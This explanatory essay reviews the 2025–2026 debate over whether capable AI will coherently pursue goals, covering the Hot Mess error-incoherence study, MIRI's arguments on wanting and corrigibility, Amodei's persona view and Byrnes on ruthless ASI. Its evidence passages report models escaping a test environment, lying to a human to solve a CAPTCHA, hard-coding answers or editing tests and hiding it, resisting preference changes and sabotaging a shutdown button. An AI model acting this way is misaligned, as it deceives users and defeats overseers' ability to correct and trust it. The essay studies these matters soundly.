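In January 2026 Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, and four co-authors replaced the survey's opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different and senseless each time. They gave a model the same question repeatedly and split its error into two parts:

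Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The target is 1.

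| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

If the model passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. On a single test of this kind, a model therefore scores as more incoherent the more often it passes. With many tests, the score also depends on how the failures are distributed across them, because tests that the model always fails add only bias.

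Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software and unit tests check the result. For multiple-choice questions they used a version based on logarithms, and found that the alternatives gave similar results. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (a harder science test), and a collection about AI risk that includes questions on being disconnected. They normally took at least 30 samples per question.

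The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The research took place in the summer of 2025. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so a trend among them may not continue.

Their firmest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. This held in every setting they tested when they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned on average. Among attempts at the same question, those above the median length were about as accurate as those below it, but their errors were much less consistent. However, asking for more reasoning through a model's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

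Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, as it mathematically must. If squared bias and variance are both 0.25, averaging five independent answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 50% to about 17%. An AI that acts in the world can't always average several attempts, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues described that last trend as noisy.

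They also ran an artificial test that comes closer to the subject of the debate. They trained small networks to imitate an *optimiser*, a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical valley, in this case one far steeper in some directions than in others. The formula for the valley was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

with its lowest point at b. The networks saw the current position and predicted the next step, and then followed their own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

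From this they predicted that failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They made an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. As a model trained that way improves, its variance and its departures from the training objective may both shrink, and the remaining error will be consistent pursuit of the wrong objective.

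### Objections and a revision

The LessWrong user RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* with the example of a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model would almost never go wrong, but its error-incoherence would be at least 99.9%. That score is no reason to think the model couldn't pursue a goal against people's interests. A rock or a broken program that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

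A commenter added that good strategies are sometimes random. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose randomly, with each move equally likely, and a measure that treats variation between attempts as error would penalize this strategy.

RobertM also thought that Hägele and colleagues had emphasised the few results in which larger models were more incoherent. He had at first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. He corrected this after a commenter challenged him, but still thought the evidence was, on balance, against their emphasis. He also argued that the small networks in the valley test were biased because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were pursuing a different goal, though either would show up as bias.

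The finding about long reasoning drew a simpler objection. Models reason longer and make more mistakes on harder questions, but nothing about a hard question should make a model's goals worse, so naturally a larger share of the errors is inconsistent. The comparison within each question answers part of this, but another reader noted that on many questions, only one or two answers have a short argument that sounds plausible, while a long argument can arrive at any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. This weakens the claim that long reasoning *makes* models incoherent, though the correlation can still be used to forecast what errors on long tasks will look like.

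The best defence of the study's relevance also came from the comments. Yudkowsky's side expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. The AI's failures should then be consistent, like those of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If errors turn out to be mostly variance, that counts a little against this expectation. RobertM answered that an AI hiding its goals would seem friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it, and might well seem incoherent too. Tests with known right answers can't settle whether an AI is hiding its goals in this way.

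One of the researchers replied to RobertM, conceding that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that a more exact name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher listed other kinds of coherence that they hadn't studied, including whether errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and promised changes.

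The conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the earlier abstract, which defines an AI's "incoherence". The revised paper defines "error-incoherence" instead, but still uses plain "incoherent" in many places. It also keeps the prediction about industrial accidents and the sentence RobertM had criticised, about larger models being more incoherent in several settings.

Hägele and colleagues changed their accompanying blog post more. They had called their results "evidence" about future failures and now call them "a piece of evidence". They replaced a heading saying that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with one about the coherence of errors. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also replaced a point about unpredictable AI still being dangerous with one about the limits of their method.

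The blog post and the paper both still argue that developers would need considerable effort to turn a language model into an optimiser. The paper adds that optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems. RobertM had left the reply to that claim to the language model Claude Opus 4.5. It pointed out that systems that write grammatical English are an equally tiny fraction, but that training finds them anyway because it doesn't search at random.

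### Three meanings of coherence

People in this dispute used "coherence" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Mazeika and colleagues' study are both about *consistent preferences*. An agent has consistent preferences if its choices between outcomes fit together, without cycles. It may still be bad at achieving the outcomes it prefers, just as a poor archer can consistently prefer to hit the centre of the target but scatter arrows all round it.

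Hägele and colleagues measured *consistency across attempts* in models' errors. A thermostat with a faulty sensor has this consistency because it makes the same mistake every day, while the archer lacks it. An agent with consistent preferences may vary its behaviour on purpose, as in rock-paper-scissors.

*Sustained work on long tasks* means keeping many steps directed at one result. Developers want this from AI agents, and the research organisation METR tracks it by measuring the length of the tasks an AI can complete, in human working time. One commenter on RobertM's post found it absurd that AIs might become less coherent as they improve, when companies were competing to do well on that measure. But an agent that makes different mistakes on every attempt can still finish a month-long project if it notices and repairs them. It can also finish the project even if its preferences about everything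 else have gaps.

This distinction explains why the studies of reasoning seem to disagree. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made models' choices between outcomes more consistent, while Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors varied more on questions where they reasoned at length. The studies measured different properties, and they also differed in method. The first switched reasoning on or off, whereas the second mostly sorted attempts by how long the model happened to reason.

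The theorems are about the first property, but the third probably matters more to the case for danger. An AI that can carry a long plan through obstacles could do great harm even if some of its preferences were cyclic. Another commenter argued, much as Bales did about the effort of repairs, that an agent far more capable than its rivals may do better to leave its remaining inconsistencies alone.

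## 2025–2026: The argument before a wider public

By 2025 MIRI's own case for danger also relied more on long, difficult tasks than on consistent preferences. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that it had mainly done technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and had since turned to warning the public. Its biggest effort was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares (by then MIRI's president) that came out in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten attributed the book's bluntness to MIRI's belief that the public was tired of carefully hedged messages. Much of the technical reasoning is in a long online supplement that MIRI's communications team assembled.

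### Wanting as a by-product of hard tasks

MIRI's supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, links capability to goals in one sentence: making AIs capable of impressive enough feats "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". Wanting something, in this sense, means reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. MIRI leaves open whether the AI feels anything.

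This definition avoids two of the older argument's problems. Suppose an AI is organising a product launch, learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and finds another. It wants the launch in MIRI's sense, even if it has gaps in its preferences about other things, so Thornley's objection to the theorems doesn't matter. Shah's twitching robot wants nothing in this sense, because it won't try to get free if someone ties down its arm. The drawback for MIRI is that no theorem shows that every capable system must steer in this way, so its claim is now about what training produces.

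Soares had made much the same claim in a 2023 post. He argued that long tasks require an AI to keep pursuing an abstract target despite all sorts of real-world obstacles, and that this looks like wanting from the outside. He also claimed, while admitting he gave even less argument for it, that the AI needn't want what it was trained to achieve. For example, aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted as many descendants as possible, but humans later invented birth control.

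One reader objected that being able to do long tasks doesn't imply having desires. Another replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that a language model already wants things to some extent when it has suitable prompts and software that lets it act repeatedly.

MIRI's *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* also argues that developers won't settle for AIs that want very little, because passivity conflicts with usefulness. When some AIs turned out a bit lazy, their makers retrained them to push harder, and a task like developing a medical cure will require much more initiative. Shah, Karnofsky and Carlsmith had made similar arguments when they looked for reasons other than a theorem to expect goal-directed AI.

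For evidence, MIRI's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* cites three models:

- OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working.
- GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computers, by claiming to have a vision impairment.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code or changing the tests. Some users said it also hid this from them.

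These models were far behind the leading ones by late 2026, but they had got round obstacles in ways their users hadn't asked for. It is less clear that they had aims beyond the task in front of them. Training may have rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for passing tests by any method that went unnoticed, and a learned habit of hard-coding the expected answer would look the same as a desire to pass. Turner had made this point about rewards in general. Better evidence of such aims would be a model that pursued the same result by very different means in situations unlike its training.

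### What remains of the mathematics

These answers about tools and passivity do not use money pumps or the completeness axiom. MIRI returns to utility functions when it discusses corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a set of passages from the supplement that a LessWrong contributor reposted, recounts the search for an AI that lets people switch its utility function by pressing a button. The failures are the same as in the 2015 paper, but MIRI now says more about what it thinks they mean.

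MIRI complains that many people saw simple mathematical puzzles and assumed that it expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical. The puzzles were toy models. MIRI reasons that if there were a natural design for an AI that accepts correction, some simple version of it should have turned up in them. Workshops with a variety of mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, didn't find a good design, and MIRI thinks real-world complications are unlikely to make the problem easier.

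MIRI also regrets calling it the shutdown problem, since shutdown was only an example. The broader question is how an AI can keep learning what people want. A badly designed one might remove the mechanism that updates its preferences, or manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict what preferences it would end up learning, adopt them immediately, and ignore anyone who says they made a mistake.

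MIRI writes of "deep structures of decision-making and planning that are spotlit by other mathematics", which recalls Yudkowsky's comparison of coherence theorems to spotlights. So MIRI apparently still thinks the theorems reveal something about how capable minds work, even where it doesn't ask readers to accept one as a premise.

The contributor who reposted the passages remembered a sentence from an earlier draft of the supplement that said the real reason MIRI's researchers were particularly confident that the problem is hard was the technical intuitions they had gained from this work. The contributor thought the book should have said so, and added that people who don't share that confidence can still find it reckless to build superintelligence now.

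The admission helps to explain why the debate is so hard to settle, since readers can't check someone else's intuitions the way they can check a proof. The inference from the toy models also has a gap, because all the agents in them are expected utility maximisers, and other designs, such as Thornley's, may not fail in the same way.

MIRI relies on a similar intuition in *Can we just make it lazy?* to argue that laziness wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. A person who hates work might build a tireless servant. Similarly, MIRI argues, an AI that stops when a job is done might find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI to do the job, and it wouldn't mind removing its own laziness either.

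MIRI also argues that an AI with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied. An AI that is content with one cup of tea but also slightly values every extra stamp in the world won't stop making stamps when it gets its tea. However, MIRI's *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes such arguments as simplifications of a reason that is harder to convey. MIRI thinks that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder.

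The servant example shows that it isn't enough for an AI to dislike its own effort. It is a weaker objection to an AI that dislikes large effects on the world, whoever causes them, although MIRI's earlier trouble defining impact suggests that such an AI would be hard to specify. MIRI doesn't state the deeper reason precisely enough for anyone to derive the conclusion from it. It does predict that penalising an AI in training for overdoing things would produce only a superficial fix that wouldn't last as the AI became superintelligent.

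### A prediction that came true?

In 2021 Ngo had asked Yudkowsky what his theory had correctly predicted. The supplement gives an example, a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences modified. MIRI says well-informed people had expected this since the 2000s, by the same reasoning that led Omohundro to expect his chess robot to resist a change of goal.

A LessWrong commenter objected that people had greeted the result as an old prediction come true, though later research into why some models don't behave this way suggested that it hadn't happened as predicted. The commenter saw the same pattern when Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, cited Omohundro's 2008 paper in reporting that a model had sabotaged a shutdown button.

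The differences between models count against a simple version of MIRI's explanation. If understanding that a new goal would interfere with the old one were enough to cause resistance, every model that understood this should resist. But MIRI's claim is mainly about much smarter AIs, and is consistent with current ones lacking stable goals. The experiment shows that a trained model can protect its preferences, but not how common this will become.

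### Reviewers on wanting

The most direct attack on this step was *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on Computational Complexity, a blog about the theory of computing. It grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but denies that we should reason about AIs as though they had preferences. It argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that an AI's apparent pursuit of goals is a property of its training. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like, and the review warns against mistaking our inability to understand a program for evidence that it has desires.

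MIRI would agree with the last sentence. It argues that training produces behaviour that looks like the pursuit of goals, and it defines wanting by that behaviour. Commenters on the review pointed out that brains are arguably computers too, and asked whether the "intentional stance" might suit language models, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The review is right that such a description is no substitute for knowing the mechanism. A description that predicts a model's behaviour in the situations its developers trained it on may fail elsewhere, and MIRI's argument depends on the description holding for systems that don't exist yet.

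Other reviewers objected to different parts of the case. Lawfare called the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. According to one reader's summary, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier both complained that the argument had changed too little in response to advances in deep learning.

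Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay whose main complaint is that the book's stories of doom can't be falsified. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

Another reviewer looked for a fuller version of the argument and found one in a MIRI paper. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* argues that certain tasks require so much goal-directedness and general capability that a misaligned AI able to do them could cause a catastrophe. The reviewer thought this argument was coherent but had very different intuitions about which tasks need such an AI, and admitted that neither side could do much more than exchange comparisons. This disagreement is narrower than the one about theorems, and experience with real tasks can provide evidence about it.

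### Amodei's objection

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, which he described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He took the danger seriously and thought such systems might be only a year or two away, but he rejected the view that training will inevitably lead them to seek power.

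As he presents it, the argument for that view begins with an AI that learns to pursue many kinds of goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Power helps with all of them, so the AI learns either to like power or to work out in every task that it should seek power. Then it treats the real world as one more task. This argument is closer to MIRI's argument from training than to the coherence theorems.

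Amodei objects that people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience building AI, neat stories about what a system will learn often turn out wrong. He singles out the hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist manner, choosing whatever actions will achieve it.

He says research at Anthropic has found that models are psychologically far more complicated. They inherit a huge range of humanlike motives and characters, or *personas*, from the human writing in their first stage of training. Researchers believe that later training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to do its work. Suppose an assistant needs sales figures from a colleague's private files to finish a report. A pure maximiser would consider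 breaking into the files to get the report written, while a model that had learned to act like a conscientious employee might just ask for them.

He nevertheless accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic case. In this version, models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be focused and persistent, especially because AIs become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. Some will also be destructive. An AI might pick up rebellion from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to eliminate the other players. It might even have a power-hungry personality and enjoy being an evil mastermind more than achieving the mastermind's aims.

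So Amodei disputes that theory alone shows that capable AIs are likely to pursue something disastrous, though he doesn't deny that they can pursue things persistently. The Hot Mess study, which came out the same month, suggests that models' failures may be erratic, but Amodei's argument for personas doesn't depend on it.

### Is the single goal an assumption?

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's description a clear strawman and collected several replies. MIRI called the description a common misconception. Yudkowsky said people talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the mechanics easier to explain. He wrote that the number of things the AI wants "bears zero relevance to anything", and that one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would have the same results.

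A LessWrong reader who largely shared Yudkowsky's fears disagreed that Amodei had attacked a strawman. The reader argued that Amodei had described the prediction fairly, because an AI that maximised the sum of many simple goals would still behave as if it were obsessed with one. In the reader's view, Amodei's mistake was to call the prediction a hidden assumption, when people had carefully argued for it as a conclusion.

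This is right about the history. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all gave reasons to expect AIs that pursue results without being distracted. But those reasons depended on assumptions that they often left unstated. In his writings on coherence, Yudkowsky tended to assume that an AI would care about outcomes, and the theorems he cited assume completeness. Amodei's argument would have been stronger if he had said which assumption he meant.

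Whether many goals amount to a single goal depends on how they combine. Suppose an AI has 1,000 kilograms of steel and can turn each kilogram into one large paperclip or one large staple. Let p be the number of paperclips and s the number of staples.

- With U = 2p + 3s, it makes 1,000 staples and no paperclips, because a staple is always worth more.
- With U = (1 − e^(−p)) + (1 − e^(−s/100)), both goals level off, but the value of staples does so more slowly. The AI makes about 15 paperclips and 985 staples.
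- With U = ln p + ln s, extra units of either become less valuable at the same rate, and it makes 500 of each.

The LessWrong reader expected almost everything to go to the goal that levels off most slowly, as in the second case, but the third case shows that this needn't happen. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because the AI uses up all the steel in every case, leaving none for anyone who needs it.

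The outcome changes if one of the goals concerns people. If p in the third function is instead the amount of steel the AI leaves for human use, people keep half. The number of goals is therefore irrelevant only if none of them favours us. Amodei's models learn their motives from human writing, which makes such a goal more plausible than it would be in a mind drawn at random. Such a goal wouldn't guarantee safety, because an AI might satisfy a goal about human preferences by distorting them, which MIRI considers much like death.

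MIRI turns psychological complexity into a reason for *more* worry. In MIRI's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a realistic AI has all sorts of strange goals, and at least one of them is likely to benefit from factories or other large-scale infrastructure. Suppose each goal has a 10% chance of being one that more resources would always serve better. An AI with one goal then has a 10% chance of wanting endless resources, but if it has thirty independent goals, the chance that at least one is of this kind is

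1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The same calculation applies to scruples. If each of thirty motives had a 10% chance of being an aversion to overpowering people, the AI would be just as likely to have at least one such aversion. Its behavior would then depend on how it weighs its motives. If it simply adds them up, a strong enough desire for resources can outweigh a scruple, whereas a person may treat some scruples as ruling an option out altogether. MIRI's *Instrumental Convergence* rests on open-ended preferences that nothing can fully satisfy. For its argument to hold, the AI must have such a preference, and its other motives must not keep it from acting on that preference.

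### Habits, scruples and the search for results

Yudkowsky's reply addresses how many goals an AI has, but not the other half of Amodei's objection, that models may not choose their actions purely by what those actions achieve. Mowshowitz responds to that half. He argues that an AI needn't be a consequentialist to seek power, because one that cared about virtue or followed moral rules would also conclude that power is good to have. But he allows that an AI that followed rules might seek power only in ways its rules permit. If one of those rules forbids taking control away from people, the disagreement is about whether that rule would last.

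He expects psychological complexity not to matter in the end, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations. It should fall away as the limitations do, and a sufficiently advanced AI would effectively act optimally. He says something like this happens when humans become very good at a particular subject. The comparison supports only part of his claim. A chess grandmaster plays closer to the best move than a beginner does, but becoming a grandmaster doesn't make her care less about her children or more willing to cheat.

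A commenter on Amodei's essay offered a different account of expertise. Novices often work out the consequences of each option and make mistakes, while experts have learned to see the right move immediately. The commenter imagined two programming agents. One calculates which actions would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is one way to raise it. The other has learned to do the things that produce good code, and may understand the argument for taking over the world without feeling moved by it.

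The commenter thought today's language models were mostly of the second kind, but admitted that humans are a mixture, since people didn't get to the Moon by habit alone. Another commenter answered that it hardly matters what any particular AI is like, because if somebody builds a useful AI that doesn't seek power, somebody else can probably build a stronger one that does, with less effort. This would make the danger depend on competition between developers. The argument also needs evidence that the power-seeking design is stronger at the tasks people care about, which the commenter asserted from general lessons about competition but did not demonstrate.

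### Byrnes on ruthlessness

The fullest reply to the evidence from present models came in February 2026 from Steven Byrnes, who in 2021 had proposed giving AIs preferences about more than the future. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agreed that current language models aren't ruthless. ASI is artificial superintelligence, and by a ruthless sociopath he meant an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He thought this a strange thing to expect of a mind picked at random. But nobody will pick one at random, so he asked how an AI could manage something impressive, such as founding a company and running it for years. Choosing actions at random would almost never work. He could think of only two explanations that work in practice:

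- *Consequentialism.* The AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.
- *Imitation.* The AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does that.

Byrnes argued that an AI of the first kind is ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it. It may forcibly drug people if it is taught that human happiness is good, and if it is taught that lying is bad, it may instead learn that *getting caught* lying is bad. He cited the experience of programmers who worked with reinforcement learning before language models became dominant and saw their systems exploit every loophole in their instructions.

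Byrnes thought language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that this explains why they aren't ruthless. But he didn't think imitation could take them to superintelligence. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make comparable progress, he argued, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. If they selected ideas by results, consequentialism would gradually replace what they had learned from humans. He concluded that we get ruthlessness by default, whether developers change language models until they reach superintelligence or some other kind of AI gets there instead.

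None of this requires a coherence theorem. A consequentialist in Byrnes's sense needs desires about the future and a way to search for plans, but it could still have gaps in its preferences. Unlike Yudkowsky's remark about paperclips and staples, the argument also explains why the good behaviour of present models might not continue.

Humans are an awkward case for Byrnes's argument that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness. By his own account, they search for ways to fulfil desires about the future, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave humans social instincts and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI anything equivalent. His argument therefore depends on what programmers know how to do, which could change.

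His other explanation also partly overlaps with the first. A commenter pointed out that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning on top of imitation, so Byrnes should be less sure where the abilities come from. The result might be an AI that pursues outcomes but keeps the humanlike motives it started with. The commenter also asked whether an AI could learn by imitation the process people use to invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone who already knows a subject, or someone who has studied it for a month, but can't imitate how a person changes during that month well enough to learn a completely new subject.

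That answer is a forecast about what language models can learn, and further progress could prove it wrong. Amodei was already reporting that models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But proofs can be checked, and in Byrnes's sealed world the models would have to judge ideas in fields where no such check exists. The commenter thought developers could probably turn a language model into an AI able to do this, but would likely make it ruthless by accident unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were extremely lucky.
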